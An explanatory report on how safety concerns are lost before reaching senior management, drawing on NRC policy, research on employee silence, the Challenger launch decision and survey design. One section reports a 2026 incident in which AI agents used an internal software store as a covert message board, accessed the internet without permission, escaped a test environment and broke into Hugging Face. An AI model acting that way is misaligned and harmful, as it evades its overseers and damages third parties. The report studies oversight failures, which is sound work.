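# Detecting whether safety concerns are filtered before they reach senior management

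## What it means for a safety concern to be filtered

A safety-culture assessment is a study of how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. Assessors survey staff, interview some of them and read company records. Nuclear operators, space agencies, oil companies and aviation authorities have all used such studies. Among the questions they raise, which now also arise at companies that develop advanced AI, is whether news of hazards reaches senior management. People who run or test dangerous technology often notice a hazard before their leaders, who usually learn of it only through several layers of supervisors and managers.

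A safety concern is a worker's belief, stated or not, that something in the technology or in the way people handle it could cause serious harm. Senior management means the executives and board members who can stop, delay or change the hazardous activity. Filtering is any loss or weakening of a safety concern between the person who has it and senior management, whether or not anyone intends it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, defines a concern by its subject, as a potential or actual issue in areas such as operations and radiation protection. Defining a concern as a belief means that a worry nobody voices still counts as filtered.

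### One concern, five versions

In a hypothetical case, Mara, an engineer at a chemical company, is reading the test records of a relief valve, which lets gas out of a storage tank before the pressure can burst it. The valve opened late in 3 of the last 40 tests. She thinks a late opening on a hot day could rupture the tank, which the company plans to fill on Monday. Only the chief executive can postpone the filling, and a supervisor and a plant manager are between Mara and the chief executive in the reporting line.

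Suppose first that everything works. Mara tells her supervisor, who sends the records to the plant manager, who calls the chief executive. The chief executive postpones the filling and tells Mara.

Suppose instead that the chief executive reads the same records, hears Mara out, and fills the tank anyway because a second valve seems to give enough margin. This is overruling, which means that senior management decides to proceed after hearing a concern in full. It is not filtering, even if the decision was terrible and the tank later bursts, because the information reached the chief executive.

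In a third version, Mara says nothing. She may remember a colleague whose career stalled after a complaint, or she may assume that the valve specialists already know. Silence, the choice not to voice a concern, is a form of filtering even though no manager has done anything that week.

In a fourth case, Mara reports everything. Her supervisor, who has only two lines for valves in the weekly summary, writes "some variation in timing, monitoring continues". The plant manager shortens that to "relief valves tested". The concern has been lost, although neither of them lied or meant to hide anything.

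In the last version, the supervisor tells Mara to leave the three late tests out of her report and mentions that her contract comes up for renewal in spring. This is suppression, meaning deliberate filtering by ordering, threatening, punishing or withholding.

The company fills the tank on Monday in four of the five versions, and an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell them apart. In the fourth version, the chief executive might even remember considering the valves. This is why the definition of overruling includes "in full". An executive who proceeds after reading "relief valves tested" has not overruled Mara, because her concern never reached the executive.

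Filtering is sometimes the right decision. Mara's supervisor might know that the test rig was broken on those three days and rightly drop the matter. In its 1996 policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns*, the NRC accepted that not every concern is valid or significant for safety, and noted that the industry raises and resolves hundreds of them a day. No board could hear them all. The difficulty is that whoever sorts them usually decides, without a second opinion, which ones the board doesn't need to hear.

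### The path of a concern

A concern that reaches senior management and does some good there passes through five steps:

1. Noticed. Somebody sees the hazard and believes that it could do serious harm.
2. Voiced. That person tells someone with authority, normally a supervisor.
3. Passed on by each level. Every manager on the way up repeats it without dropping the part that matters.
4. Understood at the top. Senior management grasps what could happen and how likely the worker thinks it is.
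5. Answered. Senior management decides, and the person who raised the concern learns what it decided and why.

Filtering happens at the second, third and fourth steps. If nobody notices the hazard, there is no concern to filter. The fifth step comes after the concern has reached senior management, but it affects whether later concerns are raised, since an engineer who never hears back has less reason to write again.

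The path resembles what the NRC asked of employers in 1996, which was to encourage staff to raise concerns, and to review those concerns promptly, rank them by their significance for safety, resolve them and give timely feedback. But this path ends at senior management, and the NRC did not expect every concern to go that far. A supervisor can settle most concerns on the spot. The full path matters when only executives can approve the remedy, such as a shutdown or a missed deadline.

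The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that writes nuclear safety standards, goes a little further on the last step. Its draft guide *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025) recommends that managers at all levels report progress on a concern to their staff and also explain the basis of safety-related decisions. If Mara is told "we looked at the three late openings and the second valve covers them", she also knows that the chief executive got her point. If she gets a no without reasons, or no answer, she cannot tell whether senior management overruled her or never heard her.

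Staff can also raise concerns through channels that bypass some of the managers at the third step. The NRC's examples in 1996 were a higher manager with an open-door policy, the quality assurance group, an ombudsman, and an employee concerns programme, which is an office outside the management line that takes safety concerns and seeks an impartial review of them. The NRC encouraged such channels but did not require them, and observed that even in a generally good environment some people will not be comfortable with the normal route.

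### Culture, climate and the regulator's vocabulary

People often confuse safety culture with safety climate. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety. Safety climate is what staff say, at one moment, about how their workplace treats safety, and this is what a survey records. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, explains why the two can differ. The deepest layer of a culture consists of assumptions that its members take for granted and find hard to put into words, so they cannot simply report them on a form. According to the report's comparison of methods, climate surveys tend to capture surface features and momentary perceptions.

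"Safety-conscious work environment" is the NRC's term for a workplace where staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation and where concerns are reviewed and resolved. The term is narrower than "safety culture", and the NRC tried to clear up confusion between the two in its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), which treats willingness to raise concerns as one of several attributes of a strong safety culture. A plant where staff raise concerns freely could still run its pumps past their service dates.

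The opposite condition is a chilled work environment, where staff hold back concerns because they expect to suffer for raising them. The NRC distinguishes this from a "chilling effect" by scale. Under its internal directive *Management of Allegations* (2024), a chilling effect arises when an event or decision leads people to perceive that the employer discourages or suppresses concerns. The environment is chilled when the effect spreads beyond an isolated case, for instance to several people or a whole shift crew. The NRC's training leaflet *Environment for Raising Concerns* gives a fictional example. A scientist at a research laboratory warns a supervisor about unsafe procedures, goes over the supervisor's head after an incident, and loses the job two weeks later, officially because of budget cuts. The supervisor then tells the others never to take a concern up the chain of command, and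 they become so reluctant to raise anything that the supervisor no longer needs to suppress concerns.

This vocabulary comes largely from two policy statements. The 1996 statement resulted from a review that the NRC began in 1993, after questions about how well it protected workers who reported problems. The statement covers contractors as well as plant owners. Workers may go to the NRC at any time, but the NRC expects that they will normally tell their employer first or at the same time, because the employer knows the plant and can act fastest. The NRC also asks that senior managers hear of any employee's allegation of retaliation and make sure that the right people look into it.

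Fifteen years later, the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) widened the subject to safety culture as a whole. It defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behavior that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to putting safety ahead of competing goals, so as to protect the public and the environment. The sixth of its nine traits is an "environment for raising concerns", which makes the safety-conscious work environment part of safety culture. The others are leadership values and actions, problem identification and resolution, personal accountability, work processes, continuous learning, safety communication, a respectful work environment and a questioning attitude. Most of the list came from a 2010 workshop with plant operators, medical and industrial users of radioactive material, and members of the public. NRC staff later added the questioning attitude to guard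 against complacency.

Neither statement has the force of a regulation. Retaliation against a worker who raises a concern is illegal, and the NRC can punish it. Under the 2024 directive, the NRC also takes a climate of fear into account when it assesses a plant, but if there is no provable act of retaliation, it cannot issue a notice of violation because no regulation applies. The 2011 statement also leaves the monitoring of values to the organisations. Both statements remain current, and the NRC cited them on its page *Safety Conscious Work Environment* in December 2025.

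### Who commissions an assessment, and what goes into it

Many assessments begin inside the company because the regulator leaves values to the companies, but outsiders can also start or force one. The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee had three in quick succession. In March 2016, the NRC (2016) told the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), that a chilled work environment existed among the plant's operations staff. TVA (2016) replied that several of its own analyses had already reached a similar conclusion. TVA's inspector general then issued another evaluation, *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight*.

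Investigators at the Millstone plant found that problems had built up because workers feared retaliation. The NRC then ordered the owner to hire an independent firm to oversee its employee concerns programme (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NRC Safety Culture*, 2017). After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed the staff of its aviation safety office, and excerpts leaked to the press. Congress responded by requiring such a survey every year.

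The NRC's 2005 guidance favours surveys and interviews by people independent of the groups they study, but the National Academies committee wanted the organisation to keep ownership of the process. Its reasons included that staff may conclude management is not serious about safety if it hands the job to a contractor, and that managers who own the process are more likely to act on the result. A company can satisfy both by hiring outsiders to collect the answers and handling the follow-up itself, but it then decides what to do with evidence about its own managers, some of whom may be filtering concerns.

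The survey is usually the centrepiece, and often an anonymous one, so that nobody can link an answer to a person. The topics that the NRC suggested in 2005 are typical:

- whether staff know the policies and channels for raising concerns
- whether managers' behaviour encourages them to do so
- whether they are willing to
- whether the channels work
- whether management can detect and prevent retaliation

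Assessors may supplement the survey with interviews or focus groups, observation of people at work, and exit interviews, in which departing staff can mention concerns they did not feel comfortable raising before. They may also count reported concerns. If many workers take concerns to the regulator and few take them to the company, or if a large share of internal concerns are anonymous, people may not trust the normal route. A long backlog may mean that nobody is resolving the concerns. The NRC warned that no single indicator is sufficient, and the National Academies committee likewise recommended using several methods together, since each has a weakness. Close observation over months reveals the most about a culture but is the most expensive method. Surveys are cheap and come with standard questionnaires.

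### The inference that a good result invites

Suppose Mara's company commissions a survey, and 92 per cent of respondents agree that they would report a safety concern to their supervisor. The board is reassured, because it implicitly concludes that senior management hears of the concerns that exist. That conclusion follows only if four further premises hold, and the questionnaire covers none of them.

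1. People do what they say they would do. The staff answered about an imagined concern, and the board draws a conclusion about real ones.
2. The answers are candid, and the people who answered resemble the people who did not.
3. A high average says something about the few who hold a concern. At any given moment most of the staff may have nothing to report, and the board is applying their answers to the handful who do.
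4. A concern voiced to a supervisor travels the rest of the way. The question was about the second step of the path, and the board's conclusion is about the fourth.

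## How concerns are lost on the way up

A concern can be lost on its way to senior management because someone stays silent, someone passes on a milder version (softening), or a manager hears it in full but takes it no further (blocking). It can also be misrouted to people who have no reason to send it on, even if nobody has bad intent. Real cases mix these mechanisms, but distinguishing them helps in choosing a remedy. For example, protection from retaliation may help a frightened engineer but does nothing for a warning that went to the wrong department.

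### Silence

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from fields such as consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and advertising. Of these, 34 could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue with a boss although they thought it important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up where they worked. The interviewees expected several kinds of trouble if they spoke, and many named more than one:

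| Expected consequence of speaking up | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Being labelled a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| Damage to relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| No effect, so no point | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

Retaliation, which is central to the NRC's vocabulary, comes fourth. An employee who stays silent because they expect nothing to change does not fit the definition of a chilled work environment, but their concerns don't reach senior management either.

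The figure of 34 out of 40 comes from interviews with part-time business students who volunteered for a study about speaking up, and much of what they had kept back concerned pay or an incompetent colleague. It is therefore not an estimate of how many reactor operators or AI researchers hide a hazard. About a third of the interviewees had withheld problems with how the organisation worked, which is closer to a safety concern. One man at a not-for-profit said staff generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process.

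Some silence does not feel like fear at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and rarely examine. They began with interviews in a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and went on to build survey measures for five such beliefs. The measures helped to predict silence even after the researchers had allowed for other explanations. Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* gives the five, roughly as follows:

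- The person who designed a process will take offence if someone suggests changing it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Raising a problem in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of the group.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking can seem risky simply because it seems "wrong or out of place". Of the rules that keep employees quiet, the one that they need solid data before speaking up is probably the most harmful where the technology is dangerous, because the first sign of a hazard often comes before anyone has the data to prove it.

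It isn't clear how far a manager can change employees' beliefs about when speaking up is risky. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that these beliefs stayed stable when experimenters primed people with anger or fear. In four organisations, the beliefs helped to explain who withheld information, and the workplace seemed to have little effect on them. If that is right, staff whose new manager welcomes concerns will still follow rules they learned from earlier bosses or at school.

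### Softening

The classic evidence on softening comes from a laboratory experiment that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the set-up. While a participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was absent, should phone home for some news, which the experimenter described as either good or bad. The absent person, actually an accomplice, then walked in.

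Of the 36 participants, 35 mentioned that there was a message. Of those with good news, 82 per cent also said it was good, but only 26 per cent of those with bad news said it was bad, even after the accomplice asked whether they knew anything else about the call. A manager who writes "relief valves tested" without mentioning a bad result similarly leaves out the part that matters.

Tesser, Rosen and a colleague followed this up in 1972 by varying who came back into the room. When it was a neutral third party, participants mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad 85 per cent of the time. When it was the person concerned, everyone relayed good news but only half relayed bad news. If the same holds in a company, an engineer would tell colleagues about a hazard more readily than they would tell the manager whose project it threatens.

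People may soften news out of kindness. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score and the friend asked about it. On a seven-point scale, average reluctance to share the score was 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed. However, the students only imagined the conversation, and telling a close friend bad news differs from telling a plant manager. Evidence from workplaces points more towards self-protection. In older studies that Milliken and colleagues reviewed, subordinates played down negative information, especially if they wanted promotion or distrusted their superior, though the findings are not consistent.

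People seem to behave differently when they have a formal duty to pass news on. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers relaying budget decisions to their subordinates. The students chose to deliver refusals face to face more often than by phone or memo. The news in this experiment travelled down the hierarchy and did not concern hazards. But if managers relay alarming news from below in the same way, the worst news will be the least likely to leave a written record.

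### Blocking and misrouting

A manager who blocks a concern understands it but doesn't pass it on. The manager may be suppressing it, or may sincerely believe that the matter is settled or is theirs to decide. Either way, blocking one concern can lead to silence later. A man in information systems told Milliken and colleagues that he had raised a concern about some policies, had been told to shut up, and had since become a "yes man". An assessor who met him a year later would hear no concerns from him.

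Misrouting is harder to see because nobody does anything that looks wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book at the centre of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The term covers the ways an organisation's division of labour, hierarchy and reporting rules keep people from knowing things that nobody is hiding from them. For example, a specialist group reports to the office that set it up, or a review form has boxes for only some problems.

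Informal networks have gaps too. Ethan Burris, a management researcher quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009), pointed out that managers at the edge of their unit's communication network depend on other employees to learn what is happening in their own department. Workers who report a hazard to such a manager and those who mention it to somebody better connected have all used the correct channel.

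### Four levels at 80 per cent

Losses that look tolerable at each level add up quickly. Suppose that a concern has to pass four levels, that each passes it on at full strength with probability 0.8, and that the levels act independently. The chance that it arrives intact is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

Suppose concerns go through four levels of management before reaching senior management, and each level passes on 80 per cent of those it receives. Of 100 concerns, 80 get past the first level, 64 the second, 51 the third and 41 the fourth. Every manager could truthfully claim to pass on four concerns out of five, but senior management would still miss most of them. To get 90 per cent through, each level would need to pass on about 97 per cent. Removing two levels would raise the share that gets through from 41 to 64 per cent, even if the remaining levels still passed on only 80 per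 cent.

The 0.8 is an assumption, and managers' decisions to pass a concern on are probably not independent. A concern that is awkward for one manager, perhaps because it threatens a deadline, is likely to be awkward for the next. Managers at different levels also learn from the same leaders whether it is safe to speak up. In 89 interviews by Detert and Treviño, summarised in Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, employees explaining their beliefs about speaking up mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. One intimidating vice-president can therefore discourage people at several levels from speaking up.

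Suppose that half of all concerns are easy to hear and half are unwelcome, and that each level passes on the easy ones with probability 0.95 and the unwelcome ones with probability 0.65. After four levels, 81 per cent of the easy concerns arrive but only 18 per cent of the unwelcome ones. About 50 per cent arrive overall, compared with 41 per cent if each level passed on every concern with the average probability of 0.8. Senior management receives a steady supply of minor concerns, which makes the system appear to work.

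Independence also matters because organisations count on several people noticing the same hazard. If three engineers reported it through three separate chains of four levels, at least one report would arrive intact about 79 per cent of the time. That protection shrinks if all three report to the same supervisor, or if they keep quiet together. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had held something back suggested that colleagues also knew of the issue and felt unable to raise it. More hopefully, Glassenberg found that members of the same team did not tend to share the same unspoken rules, so one may well speak up where another would not.

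### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had given a warning the day before, and the presidential inquiry under William Rogers took testimony from nearly everyone who had handled it, so its path is unusually well known.

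The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the four levels through which NASA managed launches. Contractors such as Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, were at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's Marshall centre were at Level III, the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, was at Level II, and Jesse Moore, an associate administrator at headquarters, was at Level I.

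On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), far colder than any earlier launch. In a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol raised its concerns and said that, in its opinion, NASA should delay. Someone on the call recommended telling Aldrich. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, took the call as advice to delay and wanted to take it up to Levels II and I. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "some questions and issues" that the right people should look into.

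The second call began at about 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature of any previous flight. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected the used boosters, explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, and that the coldest flight so far had shown the most soot blown past the seal. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He could not, though he had been trying to get the data since October. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

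Thiokol then left the line for a planned five minutes, which became about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision. One of them, Joseph Kilminster, went back on the line and read out a rationale for launching. The unspoken rule about solid data now applied to a whole company. Lund later testified that the managers normally had to show that the motor was ready to fly, but had slipped into trying to prove that it would fail.

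| Who | What they knew | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The seals had performed worst in the cold, and no flight had tested them below 53°F | Advice not to launch, and continued objections |
| Thiokol's managers | All of this | First the advice not to launch, then a rationale for launching |
| Marshall's project managers | Both recommendations | Nothing about either to Level II |
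| Aldrich and Moore | That the cold might affect the launch facilities | The decision to launch |

Reinartz confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II. This was blocking, and whether it was also suppression depends on what he believed at the time. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, had also heard about the concerns that evening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, he testified that the "reporting chain" did not require him to tell the officials in charge of the launch.

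Concerns about the seal had been getting lost long before that evening. Since 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal had failed, Lawrence Mulloy at Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. A joint task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was studying the seals in 1985 with growing alarm, but its reports did not go to Level II. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone and that the review record would show it, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the seal problems in the several inches of readiness review papers for the flight. It also found that managers at Mulloy's level believed there was ample margin, which makes softening and misrouting more plausible explanations than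 a cover-up for those earlier months.

Engineers and managers also held very different views of the risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported in an appendix that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. NASA eventually lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights. The gap between the estimates is consistent with years of concerns being softened on the way up, but managers may also have heard the concerns in full and not believed them.

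Engineers' concerns about the Challenger launch were overruled at Thiokol and filtered at NASA. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide against him. Given what Hardy had said, Thiokol's vice-presidents could in practice have stopped the launch. At NASA, Aldrich and Moore never learned of Thiokol's first recommendation or of the engineers' continuing opposition, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

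### OpenAI, May to July 2026

Forty years later, something similar happened to a set of warnings at OpenAI, although OpenAI's account is much less detailed than the testimony on Challenger. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows who inside the company had seen what beforehand.

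In May, agents began using a shared internal software store as an unauthorised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other instances of agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

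The store crashed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and repaired it over the next two days. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Tests resumed on 7 July. The agents set up a new board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

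When the leaders of the response reopened the tests, they did not know about the board, although one team had known for about six weeks and responders for more than a week. OpenAI described what the team saw in May but not whom it told, so the team may have stayed silent or its report may have been blocked. Misrouting looks more likely, because OpenAI explained that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A team interested in how models behave may see agents leaving each other notes as a curiosity, while a security responder may see the same notes as an odd detail in a network alarm. The decision of 27 June was different because the on-call staff knew about the board and judged it tolerable, which could have been reasonable given what they knew.

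The leaders in question ran incident response and were not necessarily senior management, so the episode shows that warnings were lost on the way up but does not establish what the executives knew. The account is also OpenAI's own. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, only for the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings of May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described those warnings as missed signs, and OpenAI conceded that with hindsight some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

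The rules that OpenAI announced afterwards deal with several of these gaps:

- Automated monitors of the models' reasoning and actions should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
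- A scale of severity will fix which behaviours staff must escalate. Unauthorised coordination between agents is on the list, so a message board would now count.
- The protocol covers what employees notice as well as what monitors detect, and it will name the teams to involve and the people who may pause or end a test.

Under the rule about pausing, uncertainty now counts in favour of stopping, which reverses the burden of proof that defeated Boisjoly. Parts of the scheme, including the severity scale, were still plans in August. The scheme is also triggered only by incidents, so it would not carry upwards an employee's concern that the whole approach to testing is unsafe.

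### Speaking without being heeded

Boisjoly spoke up, and the responders of 27 June gave their assessment. Both cases fit badly with the common assumption in safety research that accidents happen because people stay silent. *Walking the Plank*, an experimental study of speaking up, cites an estimate that silence plays a part in 25 per cent of aviation accidents.

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, tested the assumption on transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which about 11,000 people died. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked every turn in which someone raised a hazard. They then checked the next three turns to see whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

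Somebody raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. In 33 accidents, the crew repeatedly ignored or rejected what a colleague had said. Before one crash, a flight engineer warned twice about falling airspeed while the captain was looking for a light that marked the runway. In 82 accidents, every coded response was favourable but the aircraft still crashed, for example because the warning came too late or ice had already ruined the engines. Poor listening was weakly associated with less speaking up in the same cockpit, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation.

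Silence may still be common despite this result, because a single remark about birds near the runway was enough for a crew to count as having spoken. A first officer who mentioned the birds may have kept quiet about the captain's approach. Noort and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify silence, since a pilot who says nothing may not be worried. They also had no recordings of flights on which a warning prevented the crash, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often speaking up works. Cockpits are also unusual workplaces. The speaker sits next to the person who decides and will probably die if the warning fails, whereas Mara, the engineer in the hypothetical valve case, has two managers between her and the decision-maker and can avoid the danger by going home on Monday.

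An organisation can fail to get people to raise safety concerns, or fail to heed the concerns they raise. Researchers have studied the first problem far more than the second. *Safety Listening in High-Risk Situations*, a study of flight-deck conversations, cites a review that found only 57 studies of how people listen to safety concerns.

### When a summary becomes a fault

Managers cannot forward everything, and more paper is no cure. The readiness paperwork for Challenger was inches thick and still left out the seals.

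The commission found that Aldrich and Moore would probably have stopped the launch had they known of the concerns. This suggests that a summary is at fault if it omits something that would have changed the decision. That test works well for an inquiry afterwards, but it is less useful to a supervisor who is short of time, has to guess what the executive would have done, and may be the person least inclined to think the matter serious.

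A relatively easy way to check a summary is to see whether it still says how bad the outcome could be and whether the person who raised the concern still objects. At the end of the second call on the night before the Challenger launch, "Thiokol recommends launch" was accurate. "Thiokol recommends launch, but its engineers advised against it earlier tonight and two of them still do" would have been one line longer and would probably have led Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to pick up the phone.

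Managers can also show the summary to the person whose concern it describes. Boisjoly heard Kilminster read out the final rationale, disagreed with some of it, and did not see the page until the next day. This check takes minutes, but the time adds up when staff raise hundreds of concerns, and some people will never agree that theirs is settled. It is easiest to justify where the possible harm is severe and only an executive can approve the remedy.

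## What staff surveys about raising concerns measure

At Mara's company, 92 per cent of staff said they would report a safety concern. That can reassure the board only if they would do so. How much it matters if they wouldn't depends on what the survey asked, because staff answer some questions by predicting what they would do and others by remembering what they did.

### How a questionnaire is built

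In most safety-climate questionnaires, staff rate how far they agree with short statements, usually on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Assessors group the statements by theme and score each group. They then compare the scores with a benchmark, such as last year's result or a target, and break them down by unit.

Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey for High-Performing Aviation Organizations*, describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) built such a survey for its own staff, and they print every statement in it. Four researchers began with more than 700 statements from 13 existing questionnaires. They sorted them under ten traits of a good safety culture, which come from the International Atomic Energy Agency and closely resemble the NRC's nine, and then cut the list in three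 rounds:

1. The researchers dropped statements that fitted none of the traits well, which left about 300.
2. Outside experts rated how well each statement measured its trait, from 0 to 100. Those that averaged below 70 went, which left 146.
3. Staff representatives rated from 0 to 10 whether their colleagues could understand and answer each one. Those below 7 went, which left 75.

This procedure produces relevant, clear statements, but nobody compared the answers with what the respondents had actually done. To keep the survey under ten minutes, the FAA gave each person two randomly chosen statements per trait. Because no respondent saw the whole questionnaire, the researchers could not run the usual statistical checks on it.

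That shortcut also limits the breakdown by unit. Seven of the 75 statements come under "environment for raising concerns", so each of the seven went to about two-sevenths of the 2,879 respondents, or roughly 820 people. This is plenty for the division as a whole. But the smallest offices had about 17 respondents each, so only about five people in each would have seen any given statement. The FAA released results only for groups of eight or more, so the results for that statement could have missed an office where everyone was afraid to report.

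Survey results are worth breaking down by unit, because units differ. After a 2002 survey of NRC staff, the agency's inspector general singled out two offices that would need substantial effort to improve their culture.

Results also depend on how answers are scored. Worthington and colleagues recommend leaving "don't know" answers out of the averages. Suppose that 50 of 100 people agree that their employer resolves safety issues properly, 20 are neutral, 18 disagree and 12 don't know. Half of the staff agree, but the published figure would be 50 out of 88, or 57 per cent. These proportions are realistic. On some of the FAA's traits, including the one about finding and resolving problems, more than 20 per cent of answers were neutral or more than 10 per cent were "don't know", or both. The researchers thought that people gave these answers because they either had no relevant experience or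 were reluctant to answer truthfully.

### Five kinds of question

Statements about raising concerns fall into five kinds, which differ in what the respondent needs to know in order to answer.

| Kind | Sample statement | What it can reveal about a concern's path |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness | "I would report a safety concern" | Whether people predict that they would voice one |
| Expectation | "I would be treated fairly if I reported one" | Why people might not voice one |
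| Experience | "I have held back a concern in the past year" | Whether people did voice the concerns they had |
| Observation | "I have seen someone punished for raising a concern" | Whether suppression has happened within sight of staff |
| Outcome | "The last concern I raised was resolved" | Whether an answer came back, and so, indirectly, whether the concern got anywhere |

Two of the FAA's seven statements on raising concerns are about willingness, specifically whether staff feel comfortable reporting to their manager and to the reporting programme. Three more are about fair treatment and freedom from negative consequences. Staff who have never seen a colleague report anything can agree with these three in good faith, so their answers are expectations rather than observations. One statement is about knowing the channels, and one is about timely feedback, which is an outcome. None of the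 survey's 75 statements lets respondents say that they have held back a concern.

Survey statements about what staff expect to happen can measure doubt that anything will change, as well as fear. The FAA also asked staff to rate whether managers would make meaningful improvements based on the survey, and the average was 2.67 out of 5. Milliken and colleagues found that expecting no effect is about as common a reason for staying silent as fearing retaliation.

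A survey that asks staff whether they have held back a safety concern needs to ask first, "Have you had a safety concern in the past year?" Otherwise, a "no" could come from someone who raised their concerns or from someone who had none.

Only outcome questions measure what happens above the supervisor, and they measure it poorly. If Mara answers that nobody resolved her concern about the valve, her supervisor may have softened it, the plant manager may have blocked it, or the chief executive may have overruled it without telling her. Also asking whether anyone explained the decision would help separate the last case from the others.

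None of the five kinds shows directly whether managers pass concerns on, because the person who raises a concern rarely sees what the next level received. Managers know what they received and what they sent up. The FAA's respondents included 495 managers, 161 of them in the middle ranks, but they got the same statements as everyone else. The closest statement was about whether communication flows effectively up, down and across the chain of command. The questionnaire also defined "leaders" as everybody from supervisors to the senior managers who run an office, so a respondent whose supervisor listened but whose senior manager didn't had to give both the same rating.

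Questions about willingness to raise concerns are the weakest evidence about filtering. They cover only the second step of the path, and most respondents tend to imagine a clear, serious concern when they answer. Real concerns often begin as a doubt about something like 3 tests out of 40, and Mara might not call hers a safety concern until somebody else did.

Staff also know which answer is expected when asked whether they would raise a safety concern. Lochbaum (2017), in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, notes that nuclear workers learn in training that they have a legal duty to identify safety problems. Survey consultants found that few would admit, even confidentially, that they might neglect this duty, so staff are often asked to predict what their co-workers would do instead. The answers can be very different. Lochbaum reports that in 2013, 53 per cent of NRC staff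 said their co-workers would not use one of the agency's formal procedures for dissent, while in 2012 only 15 per cent said they themselves would not use another. Because the procedures differ, the gap is only a rough guide to how much the wording of the question matters, and staff may underestimate their colleagues' willingness to speak up as well as overstate their own.

### The plank

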